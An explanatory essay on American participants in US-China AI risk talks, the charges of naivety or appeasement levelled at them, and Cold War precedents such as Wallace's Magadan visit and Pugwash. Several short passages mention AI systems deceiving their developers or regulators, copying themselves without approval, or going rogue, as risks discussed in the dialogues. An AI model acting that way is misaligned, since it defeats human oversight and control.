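# Accusations of naivety against Americans who engage China on AI risk

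## Which Americans talk to China about AI risk, and how?

Since at least 2019, a fairly small number of American scholars, scientists, former officials and company employees have met Chinese counterparts to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The two governments held one round of their own talks in 2024 and agreed in 2026 to resume them. Critics in the United States have repeatedly accused the Americans who take part of being naive about the Chinese government, appeasing it, or doing its work without realizing it.

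An engager is any American who takes part in such talks, officially or not, whatever their view of China. Engagers include a serving Treasury secretary, former Pentagon officials, university scientists and people who work for AI companies. They meet their Chinese counterparts under quite different rules, and an accusation that fits one may not apply to another at all.

### Official and unofficial talks

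Track I means talks between governments, in which serving officials speak for their countries. Governments pay for these talks, and only Track I can commit them to anything. The first Track I meeting on AI took place behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to AP News' *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). The two sides did not formally discuss AI risks again until Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new dialogue. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls this gap a two-year freeze. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most visible American in the new round. When he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that September, AI was on the agenda along with trade and critical minerals, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks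 ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

Track II means unofficial talks among scholars, former officials and company staff. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such talks, notes that participants may have close professional contacts in government, but everyone understands that they speak for themselves. Talks that serving officials also attend, in a private capacity, are usually called Track 1.5.

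Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in unofficial "Track II" meetings to be closer, on average, to their government than the Americans are to theirs, because Beijing has more influence over universities and companies. They do not think this is a reason to exclude anyone, and they point out that Soviet scientists were in much the same position at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons. But it affects how Americans should interpret what Chinese colleagues tell them, and it may limit what those colleagues can say. It is also the most obvious basis for an accusation of naivety.

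Most Track II meetings are off the record. Under the Chatham House rule, participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Organisers differ over whether to publish names. Secrecy makes it easier for some people to attend and speak freely, as Guest and colleagues observe, but it can make the meeting less credible, and they suggest announcing only some of the participants as one solution. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit, went further in October 2025. Its dialogue on the digital economy met off the record in Beijing, and the organisers then published an agreed text and a list of both delegations (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2025).

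Unofficial participants often meet officials too. After a separate security dialogue in Guizhou that same month, the American members went to Beijing and met the executive vice foreign minister, representatives of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, and then the US ambassador, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Unofficial and official talks can also take place close together, as when AI experts held a Track II meeting in Thailand within days of the official talks in Geneva (DefenseScoop, 2024).

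The publicly known funders are mostly foundations. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the Brookings Institution's dialogue with Tsinghua University. The Packard Foundation's grant listing *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to seek non-partisan money, so that neither country's participants suspect the other side of paying to set the agenda.

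Track II meetings cannot bind governments. R. David Edelman, an MIT scholar and former official, defended them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast conversation with Ryan Hass, director of the think tank's China center. Edelman said people in government have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, so outsiders can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. The meetings usually produce either a document, such as a joint statement or a glossary, or private advice to officials at home.

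Governments are free to ignore what Track II dialogues propose, and often do. In *Don't Blink*, a CSIS commentary on US-China communication channels, Nicholas Hawkins cites crisis-management specialist Michael Swaine's observation that Track II participants have proposed and agreed on many mechanisms for handling a US-China crisis, but the governments have put few of them into practice. That record should temper some accusations as well as some hopes, since participants cannot make commitments or concessions on their government's behalf. They could still leak technical know-how, and Guest and colleagues recommend rules against sharing technical specifics for that reason.

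### The main unofficial channels

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began their dialogue in October 2019 and had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They discuss AI in national security, especially in weapons and in decisions about using them. Hass and Edelman take part. China Daily has quoted two other American members, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Chris Meserole, formerly of Brookings. The Tsinghua members include Xiao Qian and Dong Ting.

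The teams meet in neutral countries and kept meeting through the pandemic and a change of US president. By early 2024 they had reached several shared understandings, which Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* sets out. One is that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep force proportionate. Another is that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on the same nuclear principle in November 2024. This sequence does not prove that the scholars influenced the presidents, and the dialogue is so discreet that it is hard to see what evidence could.

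The teams have spent much of their effort on terminology. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they compared the definitions each government had already published for six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They did not try to negotiate common definitions. Dong told China Daily that the aim was to find out where and why the two sides perceive risk differently.

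The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists more than security specialists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is now at Tsinghua. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) describes participants from the United States, China, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, so the dialogue was never only between Americans and Chinese. Further meetings followed in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, in April 2026, London.

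These scientists publish what they agree on. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. In London they asked governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability at which a new model would need testing before release, and possibly a delay. The full text appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), an announcement from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR. The signatories considered delay especially important for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the request would place a real burden on Chinese companies. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang, a convener of the group, says that many governments, including China's, have used its statements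 in making policy.

A third channel came to light in January 2024, when the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions. The large Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and nor did Google DeepMind, though it was briefed, according to DailyAI. The talks covered AI's risks and ways to encourage investment in safety research. They were confidential, but one participant told the Financial Times that the organisers had briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of the story, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*.

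A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review counted a dozen unofficial AI discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. That looks slightly low, since these three channels alone account for at least thirteen meetings, but it is roughly right. The field is small, and the same few institutions take part repeatedly.

### What they discuss, and why with China

Misuse has moved up the agenda faster than any other risk. It means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for example to break into a power grid or design a pathogen. The London signatories expected that within a year, groups with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have.

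Another worry is loss of control, in which nobody intends harm but an AI system acts in ways its developers did not want and cannot easily stop, perhaps because it has learned to deceive them. The third main subject is military accidents. An autonomous weapon or AI-driven hacking software might malfunction, and the government it affects might mistake this for an attack. Xiao Qian, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that this confusion could itself destabilise a crisis.

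The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "AI safety". A Chinese participant in several Track II meetings, writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, found the Americans preoccupied with catastrophic risks and loss of control, while Chinese policymakers and industry people cared more about immediate issues such as content rules, copyright and American chip restrictions. The views look closer in written documents. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk except privacy. However, one area of strong overlap was whether users get enough information about an AI system, which is not a catastrophic risk. They collected the documents in April 2024,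 and they discussed doubtful cases among themselves but did not formally check how consistently they coded.

The simplest reason to talk to China about AI risk is that the harm can cross borders. Scott Singer, who convenes Track II talks, argued in a 2026 piece for the Carnegie Endowment that a model built in Shenzhen can cause a catastrophe anywhere, just as one built in San Francisco can, and that Chinese models would soon match the hacking abilities of the best American ones. Geopolitechs cites estimates from spring 2026 that put Chinese developers about seven or eight months behind. If those estimates are right, a terrorist who cannot get what he wants from an American model may get it from a Chinese one some months later. American companies also have a commercial reason to want Chinese companies to adopt similar precautions, because otherwise the precautions delay only the Americans.

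Accidents are another reason to talk, because only the Chinese government can promptly tell Washington that a Chinese system has malfunctioned. None of these arguments requires Beijing to be trustworthy. Edelman described his dialogue as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", and the case for talking depends on whether China's leaders have their own reasons to fear these outcomes. Some Chinese experts worry about being deceived themselves. According to Geopolitechs, they suspect that Washington wants guardrails when its lead is thin, and that joint testing of models could become a cover for gathering intelligence.

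### Export controls

Nearly every argument about these talks involves export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run the strongest models, so a country that cannot buy them should, in theory, fall behind. The semiconductor controls began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, as Siddiqui and colleagues recount.

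China wants the US to lift its chip controls, which raises the question of whether Americans who seek Beijing's cooperation on AI safety will end up having to accept looser controls in return. Domino Theory reported that when news of the 2026 official dialogue broke, American experts split over whether it called for looser controls or for sustained and even tighter ones. So far the talks and the controls have coexisted. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 just after Washington tightened its chip restrictions, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

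### Main events since November 2023

- **15 November 2023:** Biden and Xi endorse an official US-China dialogue on AI.
- **14 May 2024:** Officials from the two governments hold their first AI talks, in Geneva.
- **April 2026:** Senator Bernie Sanders hosts a public panel on AI safety with two Chinese scientists, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open a new official dialogue.
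- **September 2026:** At the White House, the two presidents agree on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

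## What exactly are they accused of?

### Two labels from earlier conflicts

A "useful idiot" is someone who serves a hostile power's interests without understanding that they do. People usually credit the phrase to Lenin, but nobody has found it in his writings. A senior librarian at the Library of Congress could not find it there when the columnist William Safire went looking in 1987. A British periodical had used the words in 1864, before Lenin was born.

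The phrase spread during the Cold War, mostly as an insult for Westerners the speaker thought too soft on communism. In 1959 Congressman Ed Derwinski entered into the Congressional Record a newspaper editorial that applied it to Americans who travelled to the Soviet Union to promote peace. After President Ronald Reagan, himself a hawk, agreed with Mikhail Gorbachev to scrap intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the conservative activist Howard Phillips called Reagan a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda.

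"Appeasement" was once a fairly respectable word for calming a dispute. It became an accusation after British and French leaders agreed at Munich in 1938 to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and he seized most of the rest within six months. People concluded that concessions to an aggressor invite more demands.

Calling someone an appeaser accuses them of knowingly giving something away, while calling them a useful idiot accuses them of helping China without realizing it, even if they concede nothing. A scholar at an unofficial meeting has no chips or treaties to give away, so "appeasement" fits officials better.

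### The words critics use about AI talks

"Useful idiot" and "appeasement" appear to be rare in published criticism of AI talks, though both may be more common on social media. "Useful idiot" is still used about China. Fifield (2026), in *China experts have a term for people like Wayne Brown*, applied it to the mayor of Auckland, who had praised China's economic system after a visit. Critics of AI talks have mostly used other words, which vary a good deal with the target.

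In March 2024, the Biden administration was accused of pursuing "a fool's errand". Senator Bernie Sanders drew much stronger language in 2026 when he hosted two Chinese scientists, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. According to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, said it was hard to tell whether the American left was on China's side or just naive. A Townhall column, *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), used the phrase "AI surrender". That July, Rosen wrote in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026) that Beijing was benefiting from the "unwitting assistance" of Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a politer way of calling them useful idiots.

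Rosen's phrase referred mainly to the two legislators' attacks on AI data centres, whose construction they want to pause, and secondarily to the panel. Other critics also treat talking to China and wanting to slow AI down as one offence. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, Erwin criticised effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much AI safety research. He summed up its outlook as "be nice to China" and likened its members to Cold War hippies who wanted America to destroy its own nuclear weapons. But many Americans who engage China, including Bessent, do not want to slow American AI.

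### Five claims and how to test them

Critics who use these labels tend to run together five claims, which need quite different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing will not keep its word | China breaks an AI commitment that outsiders can check | China keeps such a commitment when breaking it would pay |
| Beijing will use the talks to win looser export controls or to slow American companies | Washington relaxes controls or restrains its companies in return for Chinese promises | Talks go on while controls stay in place or tighten |
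| The Chinese delegates are not free to speak | Delegates never depart from the official line, even in private | Delegates criticise Chinese practice, or raise dangers before their government does |
| Meeting the delegates lends them standing | Beijing's proposals win supporters because of the meeting | Nobody outside the room treats the delegates or their proposals differently afterwards |
| The American is compromised, not merely mistaken | Undisclosed money, instructions or threats from the Chinese state | Open funding, and a record of taking positions that Beijing dislikes |

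There is hardly any evidence from AI itself on whether Beijing keeps its word. Outsiders have no good way to check whether China is honouring the 2024 agreement on nuclear decisions, so neither critics nor engagers can count it in their favour. The new channel for warning of serious AI incidents should be a better test. If a Chinese system causes a serious accident and Washington learns of it some other way, American officials will know whether Beijing warned them.

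The claim about export controls is well supported as a description of what Beijing wants. AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) reported that the Chinese government complained of American "restrictions and pressure" on AI after the 2024 talks in Geneva. The Carnegie Endowment piece says the Chinese delegation consisted of foreign policy experts who were there to get the controls lifted.

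There is much less evidence that talking has worked for them. Four months after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments had signed nothing on AI, and the chips that Washington had licensed for China were still not reaching it, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Washington then tightened its chip restrictions in November. Even if it had loosened them, a critic would have to show that it did so in exchange for promises about AI safety, since the two governments also bargain over trade.

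As for slowing American companies, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that users in China had used its models for an apparent covert influence campaign, which included social media comments blaming data centres for high electricity prices. Rosen attributes the campaign to Beijing, but OpenAI calls it only "PRC-linked" and found no sign that the posts had spread much beyond the campaign's own accounts. The episode suggests that somebody in China wants to stir up opposition to American data centres, but it doesn't show that anyone used safety talks to do so.

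If Beijing saw talk of AI risk as a way to hold Americans back, it had an excellent opportunity to use it in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the two countries to slow development together. But *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar rejection of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. I would not make too much of that second rejection, because the essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, which Beijing would have objected to anyway.

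The claim that Chinese delegates are not free to speak is at least partly true. Xue chairs an AI governance committee that the science ministry backs, and Zeng has described himself as "highly involved in policymaking", according to Fox News. Representative Pat Harrigan, a critic of the Sanders panel, pointed out that Beijing had barred the founders of Manus, an AI startup, from leaving China while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. His point was about Chinese protectionism, but the case also shows what the state can do to people who work in AI. But Stoll's article, which is hostile to Zeng, reports his argument that AI drives mass surveillance and discrimination, a subject that a mere mouthpiece would be unlikely to raise.

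Even if the Chinese delegates only repeat the official line, they are a reasonable source on what that line is, and they can carry a message back. The American is naive only if he mistakes the government's position for a colleague's private opinion.

Critics who object to "platforming" Chinese experts claim that meeting with them lends them standing. Sanders answered, in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could sit down with scientists. This is a fair reply to anyone who approves of the Trump-Xi summits, but it does not refute the claim, since both kinds of meeting might lend standing. The worry makes most sense for public events. Beijing is trying to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a televised appearance in the US Capitol might conceivably help its representatives look like the natural leaders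 of such a body. An off-the-record meeting in a neutral country would do little to help them.

The claim that the American is compromised is the most serious, and critics have offered the least evidence for it. Lonsdale only raised the possibility. Robert Wright collected other examples from social media in his newsletter NonZero. Nathan Leamer, who runs an industry-backed group called Build American AI, described the Chinese speakers' institutions as "CCP-controlled", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. He also shared another person's remark that a senator was "endorsing America's surrender to China". Neither post alleged that anyone had taken payment or instructions. Foundation funding doesn't rule out a secret arrangement, but an accuser needs some evidence of one.

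### "A fool's errand"

*Cooperate or Compete?* made the fullest early case against AI talks. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, published it in Force Distance Times on 26 March 2024, seven weeks before the Geneva meeting. It relies almost entirely on the claims about broken promises and bargaining, and it criticises a policy without questioning anyone's loyalty.

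The critics start with China's record. They cite the theft of reactor designs from Westinghouse during a nuclear energy partnership, and say China helped North Korea evade sanctions that Beijing had voted for. From these and other cases they conclude that cooperation with the Chinese Communist Party has consistently failed and has directly harmed the United States.

A poor record is a good reason not to rely on promises, but a much weaker reason not to talk, because many of the talks on AI risk involve no promises. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, says success would mean each side seeing what the other fears and how it is responding, and she calls trust "unrealistic". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a more hard-nosed argument from former American officials, that the talks give Washington insight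 into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The Westinghouse case is relevant to any meeting where Americans explain how their systems work, but less relevant to a meeting about which accidents to report.

Critics often miss the distinction between cooperating with China and trusting it. In a Wall Street Journal newsletter column reproduced in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), Jack Butler says Sanders advocates trusting the Chinese Communist Party, but the words he quotes from Sanders are "We need to cooperate. We need dialogue."

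De la Bruyère and Picarsic next address the main argument for cooperation, that AI safety is a public good, like public health or a stable climate, and needs China's help. They call this argument "compelling" in other fields and with other partners, citing space research and the treaty banning landmines. But they say it fails when one party acts in bad faith and exploits the others' cooperation. Their examples are that China withheld information about COVID-19 and built coal plants after repeated climate pledges.

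Defenders of engagement reply that a shared danger can give a rival selfish reasons to act. A country whose AI system gets out of control, or whose citizens use one to make a pathogen, may well be the first to suffer, whereas a country that burns more coal keeps the benefit and spreads most of the harm over the rest of the world. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects "self-interest" to drive each side's decisions about safety.

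This reply works only if China's leaders believe in the danger, and the evidence on that is mixed. Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), found that many in China regard doomsday warnings as remote and Western. If an AI system went rogue, Beijing might respond by unplugging it, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

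The evidence from Chinese research and company practice is also mixed. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a group that tracks AI safety in China. Monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced systems rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results alongside a release in the previous year.

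Self-interest also supports some kinds of cooperation far better than others. If both countries would lose from mistaking an accident for an attack, each gains by giving a prompt warning, and neither gains much by cheating. Under an agreement to slow down, however, each country might do best by secretly carrying on while the other slows down, even if it prefers a mutual slowdown to an all-out race. De la Bruyère and Picarsic therefore have a strong case against a slowdown that nobody can verify, but a rather weak one against an accident hotline.

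They also argue that AI is a worse field for cooperation than most, because the Communist Party itself treats it as competitive, relevant to the military and zero-sum, meaning that one country's gain is the other's loss. That may accurately describe how the Party sees the race for better models, but it doesn't make every outcome zero-sum. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be a loss for both countries, whoever had the better model.

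They then predict that Beijing will trade a show of cooperation for easier access to American technology and data. In their view, it will sign agreements that make American AI less competitive, break them, and demand further concessions in return for complying in future. Meanwhile, it will use state support to shape global standards in favour of its companies.

This is the most useful part of the essay, because events can prove it wrong. By December 2026 they had only partly done so. Beijing had clearly sought looser controls, as the essay predicted, but there was no public sign that Washington had traded any for safety promises. The prediction about broken agreements remained untested, since the two governments had made few commitments that anyone could check. Some supporters of talks accept that such a trade is a danger and want to rule it out. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce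 urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes exchanging technical practices without negotiating, and would exclude export controls from discussion. This addresses the fear of a bad bargain but gives Beijing less reason to attend.

De la Bruyère and Picarsic conclude that democratic countries with market economies should set the rules for AI, and that China should have to earn cooperation. But rules that bind only democracies leave out Chinese models, which can also do harm in America. It is also hard to see how China could earn cooperation without some small dealings in which it might behave well or badly, and De la Bruyère and Picarsic don't describe any.

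### Winning instead of managing

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a broader argument about US policy towards China as a whole in "No Substitute for Victory", a 2024 essay in Foreign Affairs. They objected to the Biden administration's stated aim of managing competition with Beijing, which they said put process ahead of results. They also argued that seeking cooperation through diplomacy bred complacency. They compared the administration's approach to détente, the easing of tension with Moscow in the 1970s, and preferred Reagan's policy of trying to win. They wanted more military spending and less economic dependence on China, and accepted that relations would get worse.

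This argument can hold even if nobody is fooled. An official might distrust every word from Beijing and still put off a sanction for fear of losing the next meeting. The argument could be tested by looking for measures that Washington delayed or softened to protect a dialogue. In one counterexample, Washington tightened chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. Reagan is also an awkward model for refusing to talk, since he combined military pressure with arms control negotiations.

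### When the charge becomes impossible to disprove

In May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opposed an official AI dialogue with China without attacking anyone. He told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. A Republican colleague, James Lankford, supported the talks. Blumenthal's objection includes a prediction, so he would have some reason to reconsider if the talks took place and no intellectual property was stolen.

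To show that an American who engages China on AI risk is naive, a critic has to establish what that person believed and why the evidence at the time counted against it. A bad result doesn't prove naivety, since a well-informed person may take a reasonable gamble and lose. A benefit to Beijing doesn't prove it either, because both countries would benefit from avoiding an accidental war.

An accusation of "unwitting assistance" requires none of this. The accuser need not find a payment or even a mistaken belief, only some benefit to China, and the American's sincere denial is consistent with the charge. Beijing's behaviour cannot clear anyone either. If Chinese officials endorse a warning about AI, a critic can say they want to slow America down. If they reject it, the critic can say they were never serious and the American was a fool to ask. Rosen reported that the covert campaign against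 data centres had little effect. In the same article, he called Sanders's efforts "even more reprehensible" in light of the campaign, without showing any connection between the two.

Engagers and their defenders can fall into similar habits. Someone who treats every Chinese concession as proof that dialogue works, and every refusal as proof that more dialogue is needed, has also stopped learning from events. Wright, who calls the attacks on Sanders a new McCarthyism, attributes them partly to money. A political fund that backs Leamer's group received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The funding is worth knowing about, but it isn't evidence of whether Beijing will keep its word.

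## Were earlier Americans who talked to rival powers deceived?

Some earlier Americans who talked to rival powers were certainly deceived, and critics of AI talks often appeal to that history. De la Bruyère and Picarsic's essay cites several Chinese cases, and Jack Butler, in the column that Power Line reproduced, compared Sanders with Henry Wallace, a vice president whom Soviet officials fooled in 1944. But Americans can talk to a rival power without believing its officials, so they haven't necessarily been fooled if it breaks its word. Some of the cases also resemble talks about AI much more closely than others.

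### Henry Wallace at Magadan

In May 1944, when the Soviet Union was an American ally against Germany, President Franklin Roosevelt sent Wallace on a goodwill trip through Soviet Asia to China. Wallace spent three days in and around Magadan, the Pacific headquarters of Dalstroi, a gold-mining enterprise run by the Soviet secret police. The historian Vadim Birstein writes in the Wilson Center's *Three Days in “Auschwitz without Gas Chambers”* that about 74,000 of Dalstroi's 168,000 workers that June were prisoners, and that nearly all the "free" gold miners were former prisoners whom the authorities barred from leaving.

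Wallace reported none of this. In his 1946 book about the trip, he likened Dalstroi to a combination of the Hudson's Bay Company and the Tennessee Valley Authority, Roosevelt's public power agency. He described the miners he had met as "big, husky young men" who were keen to win the war.

Former prisoners later described how the police had prepared for Wallace's visit. Guards took down the watchtowers around the Magadan camps and kept almost all the prisoners indoors for three days, showing them films. Officials filled the shops with goods from warehouses. Members of the Communist youth league put on borrowed boots and wristwatches and posed as gold miners, and office workers stood in for the prisoners who tended the pigs at a model farm. Wallace nearly exposed the deception when he asked one of the office workers about the pigs, but the interpreter stepped in. Dalstroi's director, Ivan Nikishov,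 was a senior secret policeman, but he wore civilian clothes throughout, and Wallace took him for an industrial manager.

Nikishov reported to Moscow that Wallace had asked him "stubbornly, over two days" how much gold Dalstroi produced. He told Wallace that output had risen 7 or 8 per cent since 1942, but it had fallen. Wallace also noticed that the miners wore American rubber boots, although Washington refused to supply gold mines under Lend-Lease, its programme of wartime aid. Nikishov said the Soviet Union had bought the boots for cash. Wallace seems not to have pursued the matter, even though his translator was a senior Lend-Lease official who might have been able to check.

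It is unclear how much the visitors suspected. Nikishov thought they wanted to see a prison camp and were disappointed that they hadn't. In *Where I Was Wrong*, Wallace (1952) insisted that he had known nothing about the camps, though he had heard that the Soviet government had sent many dispossessed farmers to Siberia. In *Labor paper raps Wallace’s Russian talks*, Kidney (1944) reported that David Dallin, an émigré writer on the Soviet Union, had mocked Wallace for telling audiences he could "bear witness to the willingness" with which Soviet citizens worked in the mines. Wallace was naive, because he vouched for something he had not been able to check and that informed people already doubted. By Wallace's account, Wendell Willkie, the Republican presidential candidate of 1940, had been just as impressed when he visited the region in 1942.

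Wallace admitted in 1952, after reading former prisoners' accounts, that he had been "altogether too much impressed by the show". He thought his greatest mistake was failing to denounce the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, which he had believed most Czechs supported. But he stood by other observations from Soviet Asia, including that its schools emphasized science much more than American schools did. So he learned something even from a staged tour, although he was in a poor position to tell which parts were real.

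The nearest equivalent in AI would be an American who tours a Chinese laboratory, watches a careful safety test and announces that Chinese companies take safety seriously. The test would be poor evidence for that, because the hosts would have chosen what to show. However, Americans can test China's open-weight models themselves, whereas Wallace could not independently inspect a gold mine. Most engagers go to discuss dangers that they have their own reasons to believe in, and do not vouch for conditions in China.

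### The Pugwash scientists

The Pugwash Conferences are a much closer precedent for unofficial AI talks. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the nuclear danger. The scientists came by invitation, spoke off the record and hoped to pass ideas to their governments. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) recounts that Western participants constantly faced charges of naivety and of being communist "stooges".

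The most elaborate accusation came in 1961, in a 139-page study by the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the study's fifteen conclusions in its newsletter. The staff said that the Soviet delegates were disciplined representatives of the Communist Party, had far more political experience than the Americans, and used the conferences to discredit American nuclear policy. They also said that the American scientists generally did not understand how international communism operated in science or how the Party controlled its scientists. According to Rubinson's *American Scientists in “Communist Conclaves”* (2020), Senator Thomas Dodd, who issued the study, was in effect calling the American scientists unwitting dupes.

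Soviet archives have since shown that the staff were largely right about the Soviet side. The historian Fabian Lüscher, who has used those archives, describes in *Party, Peers, Publicity* (2020) how the Party controlled the choice of delegates and gave them written directives before each meeting. The twelve-page directives for the second conference, in Canada in 1958, instructed delegates to press for an end to nuclear tests and to use the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, to show how real the threat of nuclear war had become. At the third conference, in Austria that September, the delegates were supposed to get the others to condemn American and British intervention in the Middle East. One regular member of the Soviet group, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was an informant for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

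The Senate staff had less evidence for their assumption that the Americans were easy to lead. After the 1960 conference in Moscow, the organisers publicly described the discussions as "cordial", but the Soviet delegation complained in its internal report that the Americans, especially the biochemist Paul Doty, had picked arguments from the start. The delegation may have exaggerated the conflict, since it had to convince the Party that it had defended Soviet policies. But the Senate staff conceded that their conclusion about pressure for unanimity might not apply to the Moscow meeting.

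American ideas also reached the Soviet leadership. At the 1958 conference in Canada, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that American and Soviet scientists hold small, unofficial meetings on disarmament. Aleksandr Topchiev, the loyal Party member who led the Soviet delegation, took the proposal to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the Party's Central Committee approved it that June. The first such meeting took place in Moscow in 1960.

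A year earlier, Topchiev had sent the Central Committee a paper in which Szilard defended nuclear deterrence. Topchiev called the paper a "cynical price list of cities" and advised against publishing it in the Soviet press. He was hardly impartial, but Soviet officials still received an American argument that contradicted their own policy.

Rubinson says Pugwash scientists helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. According to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista has highlighted Pugwash's role in preparing the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles.

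Missile defence is perhaps the best example, because Soviet policy moved towards American scientists' argument that such systems would drive the other side to build more missiles. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin defended the systems to President Lyndon Johnson, saying they saved lives. Five years later Moscow signed a treaty restricting missile defences.

These claims are hard to prove because many of the relevant records are still secret and influence through private conversation leaves few traces. Moscow also had other reasons to limit missile defences, including their cost and the prospect of an American system. Good relations among scientists did not stop Khrushchev from testing nuclear weapons when he wanted to. He abandoned a unilateral pause in September 1958, ten days after the Pugwash press conference in Vienna, and the Soviet Union broke a joint pause in 1961.

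If the Americans at Pugwash were duped, they still don't seem to have delivered what Soviet directives demanded. Soviet delegates to the 1959 conference had orders to insist on an immediate end to all nuclear tests and to dismiss American and British doubts about inspection and underground explosions. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests to continue, which largely avoided the problem of inspection.

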